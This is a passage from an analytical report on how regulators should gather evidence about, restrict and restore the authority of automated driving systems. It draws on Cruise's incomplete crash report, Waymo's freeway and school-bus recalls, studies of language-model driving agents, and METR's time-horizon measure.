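Cruise could have filled in most of the federal form truthfully and still concealed the worst part of the crash. It could have reported that the car had hit a pedestrian, that the automated system was on, and that an ambulance had taken her to hospital. The missing fact belonged in the narrative and was visible in the video. The DMV found out because another agency knew about it; the DMV's own process had not detected the omission.

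An evidence gate can't work if the company seeking or holding a permit decides which evidence the regulator sees. The DMV can suspend a company for submitting misleading information, but this helps only after someone discovers the problem. After a serious crash, a regulator should get the original recordings and vehicle logs directly, within a fixed time, and compare them with the written account. A company that expected this check would also have less to gain from a carefully worded summary.

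The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each car to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that an investigator can read with a commercially available tool, and requires the company to keep the data for three years. A recorder that stored only this minimum would have captured the Cruise car's first impact but missed the dragging that followed. Recording should continue until the car has come to its final stop and people have dealt with the emergency.

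Independent evidence, such as police notices, ambulance logs and street camera footage, can also reveal events that a company left out of its filings. It would work best if the regulator routinely compared it with those filings, since Cruise's omission was discovered only because two agencies happened to talk.

### The dispute over redacted reports

NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields of the federal report: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA says the other fields contain nothing confidential, since similar crash information is widely available from police and public databases.

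The software version, operational design domain and narrative are among the most useful fields in an incident report for checking an evidence gate. A reader needs the version to know whether the crash involved the software that passed the tests, the operational design domain to know whether the car was somewhere it shouldn't have been, and the narrative to know what happened. Without these fields, a reader can count crashes but often can't tell whether a company has broken the conditions of its permit.

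Tesla has used these exemptions extensively. In 2025 it redacted the narratives of its robotaxi crashes in Austin, while Waymo published detailed ones. The same year, *The Washington Post* went to court to obtain withheld information about crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance. Tesla asked the court to keep the information confidential, arguing that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked.

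This argument is reasonable for some information. If a report explained why the software had confused a lorry with a bridge, a rival might learn something about how the software works. But a statement that the car turned left and hit a cyclist reveals no trade secret, and the cyclist and any witnesses already know what happened. Waymo publishes such descriptions in its reports and still competes.

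NHTSA tells companies to redact only the specific words in a narrative that need protection. But it keeps properly claimed material confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so even a weak claim can delay a narrative's release for a while. Separating the factual description from the technical explanation would avoid most of the conflict. The description would always be public, and the company could ask to withhold the explanation.

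NHTSA could make a similar compromise on version names by publishing a code, such as "version 14", instead of the company's internal name. Readers could then see whether crashes clustered in one release. Competitors would see this too, but the public has a stronger interest in knowing.

### What a sufficient record would contain

Crash reports record harm after it has happened. To decide whether an agent should keep its authority, a regulator also needs to know about near misses, how often the agent went outside its permitted limits, and whether the company fixed the cause.

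| Information | What the company should record | What the US rules described here provide |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Hard stops, swerves and very small gaps, with the reason for each | California: hard braking. NHTSA: none |
| Envelope exits | Every departure from the permitted conditions, how long it lasted and whether the car detected it | NHTSA: whether a car was within its domain when it crashed |
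| Remote interventions | Each request, the response time, the instruction and the result | California: some details when a car is immobilized |
| Software version | The release and map in use during every event | NHTSA: version in crash reports, which a company may ask to withhold |
| Exposure | Miles by version, road type and hour; encounters with hazards such as work zones | California: miles. NHTSA: none |
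| Corrective action | The cause, the repair and evidence that it worked | NHTSA: details of faults that lead to recalls |

The federal order does not require a report when a car drives into a closed work zone without hitting anything, which Waymo said happened on Route 101. A regulator with the record in the table could see that 20 cars had entered work zones, that 18 of them were running the same software release, and that the rate had not fallen after the company's repair. It could then restrict that release before anyone was hurt.

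NHTSA's objection about the burden of near-miss reports is strong if each one takes as long as a crash report, for which the agency allows two hours. At that rate, if near misses were 100 times as common as reportable crashes of automated cars, reporting them individually would take more than a million hours a year, compared with about 19,000 for the whole current reporting system.

Companies can report near misses without writing a narrative for each one. Software can count them automatically, and staff can investigate the most dangerous ones and a random sample of the rest. The regulator would receive monthly totals and could ask for the recordings behind any of them. The regulator would also have to set the definition of a near miss, for example as a moment when two road users would have collided within one second if neither had changed course. Otherwise, a company could improve its record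 by adopting a narrower definition.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation collects near misses partly by protecting the people who report them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it accounts of mistakes and dangerous situations, and NASA removes the names before sharing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and operators have to report accidents separately.

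Voluntary incident reporting is good at revealing hazards that nobody would otherwise disclose, such as a confusing runway sign. It can't show how often these hazards occur, because people choose whether to report them.

A similar channel would suit the people who work with automated vehicles. A remote assistant could report that requests were piling up every Friday night, or a test driver could report that managers were discouraging takeovers. The channel should protect these workers but not their employer, which already has the vehicle logs and should have to hand them over. More than 100 people at Cruise knew what the car had done, and any of them could have used such a channel to tell someone outside the company.

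## Restricting an agent after deployment and restoring its authority

If an agent turns out to lack an ability its permit assumes, someone should withdraw the authority that depends on that ability and restore it only on new evidence. This takes six steps: a trigger, a restriction, a diagnosis, a fix, proof that the fix works, and restoration. Waymo restored its freeway service in the summer of 2026 after fixing a fault around construction zones, but by autumn its cars were driving into closed lanes again.

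### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. It was the first US company to do so, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of what went wrong. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April it happened five more times. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. This was Waymo's second freeway restriction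 in about a month, although news reports usually call it the company's first freeway pause.

Waymo said that in the May incidents its software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, which for software is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and doesn't require the cars to go to a garage. The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo cars capable of driverless freeway driving, not only those that had entered a closure.

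The original filing with NHTSA, dated 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms, but Waymo had added details by 2 July. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. Every car had the update by 29 June.

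Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Public freeway rides returned to Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that the company expected the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days. Starting with one city was sensible, but a few days of public rides there could add little evidence about how the cars handle construction zones. The recall report contains no test results, so an outsider couldn't judge how well Waymo had checked the fix. The company added freeway rides in Austin in September.

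Eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. That period includes 5 November, when three cars drove into the closure on Route 101. On 6 November, another car tried to pass the police on Interstate 280. Several officers had to block it with their cruisers, and the California Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

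That day, Waymo changed where its cars could operate so they would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into closed lanes, Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports. That made 11 since the start of October, in addition to the 13 in spring.

The California DMV's order followed on 11 November. It restricts Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, so no Waymo car may use a California freeway without a human driver. According to CBS News, the department said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), but the public didn't learn of the order until 17 November.

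The suspension affected the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Accounts differ only on how many places Waymo serves in total. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas, while Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a second freeway recall, this time covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. To regain freeway access in California, the company must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations". The department has not announced a pass mark or a date.

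### The school-bus recall

Waymo's school-bus fault began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. Because of the change, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo describes this sequence in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

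The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known failure occurred on 22 September. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus that month, and that NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

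NHTSA emailed Waymo about 19 illegal passes of school buses that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted Waymo's cars to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined without explaining why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The cars already had the correction and kept running, although Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) describes the recall as removing them from the road. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault. The schools counted more incidents, 19 passes in Austin and six in Atlanta, because they included every pass they knew of, whether or not it led to a citation or had the same cause.

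The violations continued. According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, in January 2026 a car stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote assistant had mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. Changing the car's prediction software wouldn't prevent that mistake.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the correction had worked. The agency said most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. It hasn't disclosed the total, and the query isn't a finding of fault, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, is also looking into the incidents.

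The correction could have helped a lot without solving the problem, even if most of the incidents came after it, because that share depends on how much driving came before and after. Suppose the cars illegally passed 20 buses in the two months before the correction and 30 in the ten months after it. Then 60% of the incidents came afterwards, even though the monthly rate fell by 70%. If the fleet also grew, the rate per encounter would have fallen by even more.

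Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a citation requires someone to see the violation and act on it, and schools close for much of the summer. Violation counts from school-bus cameras would be much better evidence.

### What would prove a fix

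To prove a fix, a company has to show that failures are now rare among the encounters in which they used to happen. Millions of ordinary freeway miles say little about closures if the cars meet few of them. The same arithmetic that applies to crash-free miles applies here, with encounters in place of miles. This table assumes, for illustration, that a fleet meets 50 separate closures a night:

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Encounters needed with no failures | Encounters needed with one failure | Nights needed with no failures |
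|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 600 |

Even at a rate of one in 1,000, this fleet would drive into a closure about every 20 nights. The target therefore has to depend on fleet size, because a rate that was tolerable for fifty cars may be unacceptable for thousands.

The encounters also have to be independent, meaning that knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict the result of another. The three cars that entered the Route 101 closure weren't independent trials, because they probably faced much the same cones and lighting, and whatever confused the first car could easily confuse the next two. The 13 spring incidents happened on only three dates, with seven on one day and five on another.

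Clean encounters come in clusters too. If *m* cars pass each closure and their results have a correlation of ρ, then *n* passes are worth roughly this many independent ones:

**n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Suppose three cars pass each of 1,000 closures without entering. If the correlation between results at the same closure is 0.8, the 3,000 passes are worth only about 1,150 independent trials. They rule out failure rates above about 1 in 385, whereas 3,000 independent passes would rule out rates above 1 in 1,000. A company that wants stronger evidence needs more closures, on different roads and nights, rather than more cars at the same closures.

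Each car still counts toward the danger, though, because three cars can hit three workers. Repeated entries are also evidence of how well the company responds. If the cars enter a closure several minutes apart, the company has had time since the first entry to warn the rest of the fleet.

Simulation can help because engineers can recreate the seven Bay Area entries and then vary the cone spacing, lighting and surrounding traffic. They should run the old software first. If it doesn't drive into the simulated closure, the simulator hasn't reproduced the fault, and a clean result from the new software is very weak evidence that the fault is fixed.

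Staged closures on a test track add real sensors and real cones. If the old software entered one closure in 20, it would have only about a 5% chance of avoiding all 60 staged closures. If the new software avoids all 60, that is therefore good evidence of an improvement, but not of a failure rate below one in 1,000.

A company can collect the remaining encounters on real freeways with safety drivers. California's order still permits this, and Waymo says it is continuing freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. When a driver takes over before the cones, engineers should count a failure if the car would otherwise have entered the closed area. They also need the road agency's list of closures as well as the car's log.

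A good diagnosis can reduce the number of road encounters needed. If engineers know that the car fails when a lorry beside it makes the closed lane look safer, they can stage that situation hundreds of times. But a diagnosis can be wrong or incomplete. After Waymo's June update, its cars entered closed lanes again, so either the update didn't fully correct the known causes or there was an unknown cause. Tests limited to the known causes could have missed an unknown one.

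The tests should also count needless stops. A car that brakes for every stray cone would stay out of closures, but a driver following it at 65 miles an hour might hit it.

### Software updates and old evidence

The school-bus fault shows how an update can weaken evidence about a part of the software that nobody meant to change. The feature for priority vehicles existed before August 2025 without causing this problem. After Waymo updated the prediction software, its earlier record with school buses came from a system its cars no longer used.

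California's 2026 rules wouldn't require a permit amendment for a release like that one. An operator needs approval to add freeways to a city-street service, because they are a new type of road, but not to introduce new prediction software, even if it changes the car's behaviour on every road in the permit.

Other parts of the California DMV's rules narrow this gap a little. The department can immediately suspend a company that deploys automated functions it didn't disclose in its application, and a company that reports a safety defect to NHTSA must send the DMV a copy the same day. But an update can change how a disclosed function works without adding a new one, and a company can report a defect only after someone has found it.

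Requiring a permit for every release would go too far, because it would also delay safety fixes. A company can limit the risk of an update with regression tests, which run the new software on situations the old software handled correctly. To catch the school-bus fault, the test would have to continue until the bus switched off its lights, because a test that ended when the car stopped would have passed the faulty release.

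Waymo's other November recall concerns a similar fault, in which a car stops correctly but doesn't stay stopped. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished correcting the fault in early November.

Another precaution is staged release: installing new software on a few cars and checking the results before moving on to more. It works well for common faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose 100 cars run a new release for ten school days and each meets one stopped school bus a day, for a total of 1,000 encounters. If the fault appears in one encounter in 20, engineers will almost certainly see it. If it appears in one in 1,000, they have about a 37% chance of seeing nothing. A release that starts in the summer holidays may meet hardly any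 school buses, so the company should also count encounters before it moves to the next stage.

If a faulty release reaches the fleet, the company can roll back to the previous one. This is usually faster than writing a correction, but it brings back every bug the new release had fixed, and the old software may not match the current map. A company should therefore keep the previous release ready and practise the switch.

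Waymo corrected the school-bus fault with new software. The last car received it 18 days after Waymo decided to deploy it and eight weeks after the first known failure. Since the behaviour appeared only with the August release, a rollback would probably have removed it sooner, though it might also have undone other safety improvements. A rollback would have been less useful for the freeway fault, because the June recall covered every freeway-capable car and didn't identify an earlier release without the problem. Waymo had to keep the cars off freeways instead.

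### How California restricts and restores a permit

Under California's 2026 rules, the DMV can limit how many cars a company runs, or where, when and in what conditions they drive. It can also require a test driver or support worker in each car. If it finds an imminent hazard, the restriction takes effect immediately. The company then has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

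To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has addressed the problem. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied with the data. The rules don't specify how many encounters the company needs, who should check the data, or whether the department has to publish them.

A company that wants to add freeways to its permit for the first time must complete 25,000 test miles, but the procedure for lifting a restriction sets no minimum mileage. The department can ask for more than the procedure requires, and it should, because a company whose cars have repeatedly entered closures has given it more reason for doubt than a newcomer has.

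A sound order would state the conditions for return in advance. For example, the DMV could require the new software to stay out of the closure in every recreation of the spring and autumn entries, then to stay out of 300 staged closures and 3,000 separate real ones with safety drivers aboard. An assessor chosen by the DMV would check a random sample of the recordings. If the company met these conditions, a small part of the fleet could return to one freeway, and the first entry into a closure would end the trial.

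The last condition matters most because it settles the next decision before there is pressure to keep the service running. If Waymo had followed the same rule after July, it would have stopped freeway rides after the first of the 11 autumn entries, and most of the other ten would probably not have happened.

### How much authority to withdraw

The DMV could have restricted Waymo more broadly, because its rules allow it to immediately suspend cars with an open recall of their automated driving system, and the November freeway recall covers Waymo's whole fleet. But the department has left the company's surface-street service running. Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week.

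There is a strong case for restricting only the driving affected by a fault. Waymo's robotaxis drive roughly five million miles a week. The company's published comparison with human drivers implies that replacing those miles with human driving would lead to about 15 more injury crashes. Stopping the whole fleet to correct a freeway fault could therefore injure more people than it protected. A regulator may also act sooner if the restriction disrupts passengers less, and the cars that keep running continue to produce evidence about everything else.

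But a narrow restriction works only if the cars can follow it without using the ability that has failed. On 6 November, Waymo tried to keep its cars on freeways while reducing their exposure to closures. That still required the company to know where the closures were or the cars to recognise them, and three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. A ban on all freeways is broader but much easier to follow, because a car can identify freeways from its map. The Austin district's request had the same advantage, because a car that is off the road when children travel to school doesn't need to recognise a school bus.

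A full suspension makes sense if nobody knows how far a fault extends, or if the regulator can't trust the company's account of it, as with Cruise in 2023. It would also be reasonable if a company kept breaking narrower limits.

Some people object to relying on withdrawing an agent's authority after an incident, because by then the agent has already been tested on the public. Unlike passengers, who can choose another taxi, road workers and children getting off school buses can't opt out. The objection has force here because construction zones and school buses are ordinary parts of driving, so Waymo could have known before any accident that its cars would meet them.

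When Waymo returned to freeways in July, the open question was whether one particular correction worked, and the company could have collected far more evidence on that with safety drivers aboard. The usual reply is that testing cannot find every fault, and that waiting for perfect software leaves people with human drivers, who also hit road workers and pass school buses. This is a good reply for a fault nobody could reasonably have anticipated, but it is much weaker once the fault is known.

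Regulators can also reduce the public's share of the risk by acting on violations instead of waiting for injuries. California did so in November, but only after 11 entries in six weeks, several of them possibly outside the state. Acting after one or two would have cost Waymo some freeway revenue but spared road crews most of that exposure.

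## Language-model agents that drive

Waymo attributed its freeway incursions in May partly to software that failed to recognise construction zones. Developers hope that foundation models will handle such scenes better because they are trained on huge collections of text and images, which probably contain more roadworks, parades and overturned lorries than any one fleet has encountered. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can turn a camera picture of cones and a flashing arrow into "the right lane is closed ahead". The way the car uses that output largely determines how hard the car is to verify.

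### Where the model sits in the driving loop

In the most cautious arrangement, the foundation model only describes the scene, and a conventional planner chooses the path. An ordinary object detector picks from a fixed list, such as car, cyclist or cone, so engineers can count its mistakes for each item. This is harder with a free-form description, which can omit a worker standing beyond the cones or include one who isn't there. Sabir and colleagues warn that fluent text can also hide a conflict between sources, such as a map that shows an open lane and a camera that shows cones. Engineers therefore have to test whether mistakes in the description change how the car drives. Some systems send the planner embeddings instead of text. Embeddings are lists of numbers that another network can use but a person can't read, so mistakes are even harder to find.

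The foundation model can instead give a conventional controller high-level instructions, such as "keep left" or "wait". These are easier to check, because a program can reject any that aren't on a permitted list. But a permitted instruction can still be wrong for the street. For example, "keep left" may be the right way around traffic cones but unsafe because of a cyclist on the left. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this problem the semantic–physical gap, because an abstract instruction leaves out the positions and movements that determine whether it is safe. The instruction is also based on the scene as it was when the model received the image, so a slow model may direct the car around something that has since moved.

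In the third arrangement, the foundation model produces the path or the controls itself. *LMDrive* (2023) takes sensor data and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs control signals. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents EMMA, a Waymo research model based on Google's Gemini, which outputs the points the car should pass through next. This arrangement has no intermediate instruction to inspect, so a separate checker has to judge every path against the lanes, the speed limit and nearby road users. Any delay in the model also delays the steering and braking. Asking the model to explain itself is only limited help, because in the NVIDIA experiment described earlier, the written reason changed in only about half of the cases where the planned path had moved furthest.

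Some developers use a language model only in training. In VLM-RL, one of the systems reviewed by Sabir and colleagues, a vision-language model scores simulated driving, and a separate program learns to drive from those scores. The program can then drive the car without running the slow model, but mistakes in the model's scores may have affected how it drives.

Inconsistent outputs are a problem in all of these arrangements. Suppose a model picks the right instruction for a given scene 95% of the time. A single test will usually pass, and even 20 repeats have only about a 64% chance of revealing the fault. Developers can make a model always choose its most probable output, but a slightly different image may still change the instruction.

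### What 42 groups of studies tested

The review by Sabir and colleagues covers work released between January 2023 and 3 August 2026. They grouped papers about the same system so that a preprint and its journal version wouldn't count twice. Seventeen of the 42 groups are about driving.

| Most realistic setting | All 42 groups | The 17 driving groups |
|---|---|---|
| Offline data | 21 | 7 |
| Interactive simulation | 20 | 9 |
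| Controlled real-world trial | 1 | 1 |
| Sustained deployment | 0 | 0 |

In 14 of the groups, the system changed a later decision in response to the outcome of an earlier one. This is the most advanced ability on the review's scale, and 13 of the 14 systems showed it only in simulation.

The driving studies test fairly well whether a language model affects the interpretation of a scene. Sixteen of the 17 groups include a strong or moderately strong comparison, for example between the full system and the same system with one component removed. Twelve test directly whether the meaning of the scene, such as another driver's intentions or a local traffic rule, changes the result. These counts show how well researchers examined the question, not how often the language model helped, since a direct test can have a negative result.

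The evidence on failures is much weaker. The review rates robustness as partial in nine driving groups and inadequate in eight. None of the 17 fully tests what happens when sources disagree or information is missing, and 13 don't test it at all. This gap is serious because a car may approach a closed lane that its map shows as open. Systems that respond to outcomes are more capable, but they don't have better safeguards. Of the 14 groups with such systems, 11 raised high concern about authority, safety and governance.

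Outsiders would struggle to repeat most of this work. The reviewers found public code for 21 groups, but prompts or configuration files for only six. Four groups had published code, data and prompts.

One team produced all the preprint's ratings, using AI models to help find papers and extract information. One trained reviewer checked the full text of each eligible group. The repeat check that reproduced 37 of the 42 evidence levels also reproduced 280 of 336 judgements about research methods, or 83%. The broad result is more reliable than any single rating, because several small errors are unlikely to make a set of simulations look like a long-running service.

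The review also covers only public reports in English, and Sabir and colleagues expect it to under-represent private industrial tests. It found no sustained deployment in the published studies that met its criteria, but some cars on the road may still use a language model.

### The one real-world study

The only controlled trial used a radio-controlled toy car that steered round traffic cones in a hallway (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Generalizing End-To-End Autonomous Driving In Real-World Environments Using Zero-Shot LLMs*). An iPhone on the car was its only camera and ran a small neural network that controlled the steering and throttle. The car could reach 24 miles an hour, but the researchers kept it below 10.

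The small network learned from 60 short drives, each with one cone or a clear hallway. The test course had cones and bins in a zigzag, so the car had to go right and then left. A language model received an image from the camera, worked through five questions about the obstacles and gaps, and returned LEFT, MIDDLE or RIGHT. It did this "zero-shot", meaning that nobody had trained it for the task. The small network followed the latest direction until a new one arrived. A run succeeded if the car passed all the cones without touching a cone or a wall.

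| Source of directions | Average response time | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-LLaMA2 | 7.8 seconds | 83% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7.1 seconds | 75% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 7.3 seconds | 75% |
| LLaVA-LLaMA3 | 5.9 seconds | 63% |
| Small network alone | – | 40% |

Dong and colleagues report 30 runs, but no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 75%, so at least two of the models must have had a different number of runs. If the best model and the small network alone each had 30 runs, they succeeded 25 and 12 times, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 30 runs, the weakest model would have succeeded 19 times, which is less convincing evidence of an improvement over the network alone.

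The language models were also compared with a weak baseline. The small network had learned to pass a single cone on either side, and when it drove without a language model, it sampled a direction from its own estimated probabilities. A network trained on several cones, or a simple program that steers towards the widest gap, might have done as well as the language models. The study therefore shows that directions from a language model can help a poorly trained controller, but not that the car needed a language model.

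In a further test, Dong and colleagues added moving cars and pedestrians. LLaVA-LLaMA2 succeeded in all ten runs with a car, eight of ten with a pedestrian, and six of eleven with both. ChatGPT-4o succeeded in five of ten, six of ten, and three of nine, respectively. The researchers give no results for the small network alone in this test, so it is unclear whether the language models helped.

The response times would be a serious problem on a road. At 35 miles an hour, a car travels about 110 metres in seven seconds. Because the toy car kept following each direction until the next one arrived, it could be acting on an image about 14 seconds old. The sample envelope for a city robotaxi earlier in this report allowed 0.2 seconds. The small network reacted within milliseconds, but it couldn't correct a bad direction because the researchers discarded its output whenever a language model was in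 charge.

The paper's sample answers show that the models could be inconsistent. For one image, LLaVA-LLaMA3 described the larger gap as being on the right and then sent the car left, which happened to be correct. For another, ChatGPT-4o wrongly chose left when the researchers asked only for a direction, but correctly chose right when they asked the five questions. The wording of the prompt is therefore part of the system's configuration, and an evidence gate should record it along with the software version. Strong backlighting and reflections also caused the models to choose wrong directions.

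Dong and colleagues didn't report how often a person intervened, and they didn't test a fallback or a lost connection. The connection matters because the models ran off the car, ChatGPT-4o on OpenAI's servers and the others on two powerful graphics processors. The trial also didn't involve traffic law, roads or passengers.

Sabir and colleagues place this study at E3, which requires a real transport environment. That seems generous, since the study used a toy car in a hallway. On a stricter reading of E3, their review contains no controlled trial of a language-model driving agent on a road or a test track.

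### The staged roadmap

The roadmap in the review ties each increase in authority to evidence, not to the model's size or sophistication. At first, a language model should only read data or advise people. It should show its sources, its uncertainty and any conflicts, and an accountable person should review its advice.

Next, the model may take limited actions in simulation. Each action needs advance authorisation, an independent monitor and a way to undo it. At this stage, engineers test how the model handles rare events, failed tools and cyberattacks. In the real-world trials that follow, they record every intervention, fallback, delay and failure. During these trials, a driving agent's planning and control stay independent of the language model. Sustained deployment comes last and requires the E4 evidence described earlier.

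Sabir and colleagues also propose comparing four versions of a system under the same conditions. The counts in this example are invented:

| Version | Entries into 200 staged lane closures |
|---|---|
| Conventional driving system | 20 |
| Language model without the conventional system's tools | 60 |
| Language model directing the conventional system | 4 |
| The same, with permission checks, an independent monitor and a fallback | 0 |

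In this example, the language model is a poor driver by itself but helps the conventional system a lot, and the safeguards prevent the remaining entries. A company that tested only the last version couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the language model or predict what would happen if the monitor failed. Dong and colleagues tested counterparts of the first and third versions.

The roadmap does not specify how many trials are enough, how long they should last or how much delay is acceptable, so a regulator would have to set those numbers. Even the failure-free result in the last row would only rule out failure rates above about 1.5%, by the 3/n rule.

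### Learned models in commercial cars

Waymo's robotaxis use a much more developed version of the toy car's split between fast and slow models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two main parts, the first of which is a sensor fusion encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The second is a vision-language model, trained using Gemini and then adjusted on Waymo's driving data, that interprets rare and complicated scenes from the cameras. A set of Waymo slides also describes a decoder, which outputs the car's driving actions and predictions about other road users. The slides list embeddings from the vision-language model among the intermediate outputs, so at least some of that model's output is not text a reviewer could read.

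*Waymo AI*, bengravell's personal summary of Waymo's post, reports that the driving model's output goes through a separate safety validator. If so, Waymo follows the principle that a different system should approve a planner's proposals. A safety reviewer would still need to know what the validator can reject, how often it does so, and which sensors and maps it shares with the driving model.

*Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) presents Waymo's post as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. The phrase "demonstrably safe" is Waymo's own. A description of the architecture helps outsiders ask better questions, but it isn't evidence that the system works.

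Their crash record is still the best public evidence about Waymo's cars. But it covers the complete car, so it can't show what the vision-language model contributes, and most miles are uneventful enough that the slow model may hardly matter. Outsiders also can't tell from Waymo's explanation of the May freeway incursions which part of the system was at fault.

Four results would tell a reviewer much more:

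- how often the slow model changes the car's path
- how old its output can be when the car acts on it
- what the car does when the fast and slow parts disagree
- how the car performs in rare scenes with the slow model switched off

Waymo could measure all four in simulation and check a sample on a track. Publishing the totals would reveal little about how the model works.

Other developers rely on a single end-to-end model, which turns sensor data directly into driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues against this in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He points out that even the best AI models still hallucinate, or produce confident but false outputs, and he thinks it is risky to rely on one such system. This is reasonable, because a single model leaves fewer places to catch a mistake. But Thirumalai is talking about his competitors,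 and Waymo has a long head start to defend. An end-to-end model with a strong independent checker could be easier to verify than a system of many parts that all depend on the same faulty camera.

Waymo (2026) also argues that AI is only as effective as the governance that evaluates it. On that view, outsiders need to assess the release process rather than the model, but Waymo has published only its twelve release criteria, not its targets. A published release standard is even more important for competitors with end-to-end models, because these models produce fewer intermediate results to examine.

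### Why general agent benchmarks don't fill the gap

Developers of AI agents often cite the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

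A 16-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work unsupervised, and the agent may finish them much faster than a person would. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which were roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

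A rough calculation shows how far both rates are from what driving needs. Suppose an agent fails at a constant average rate, once every *k* hours. By the formula used earlier for crash-free miles, its chance of getting through *t* hours without failing is e^(−t/k), which gives a 50% horizon of k × ln 2. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would therefore fail about once every 23 hours, and its horizon would shrink quickly as the required success rate rose:

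| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.99% | 8 seconds |

The average human driver has a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is once every 12,000 hours, so the chance of driving for an hour without one is about 99.99%. On METR's scale, this driver would have a 50% horizon of about 8,300 hours, or almost a year of nonstop driving. The comparison is loose, because an agent can fail a task by giving up, which is more like parking safely than crashing. But it shows why a success rate that is useful for writing software, where a person can discard a bad attempt, would be far too low for driving.

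One of the measure's main developers similarly writes in METR (2026) that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. If the tasks weren't diverse enough, the test could leave out the kind the agent fails at in use.

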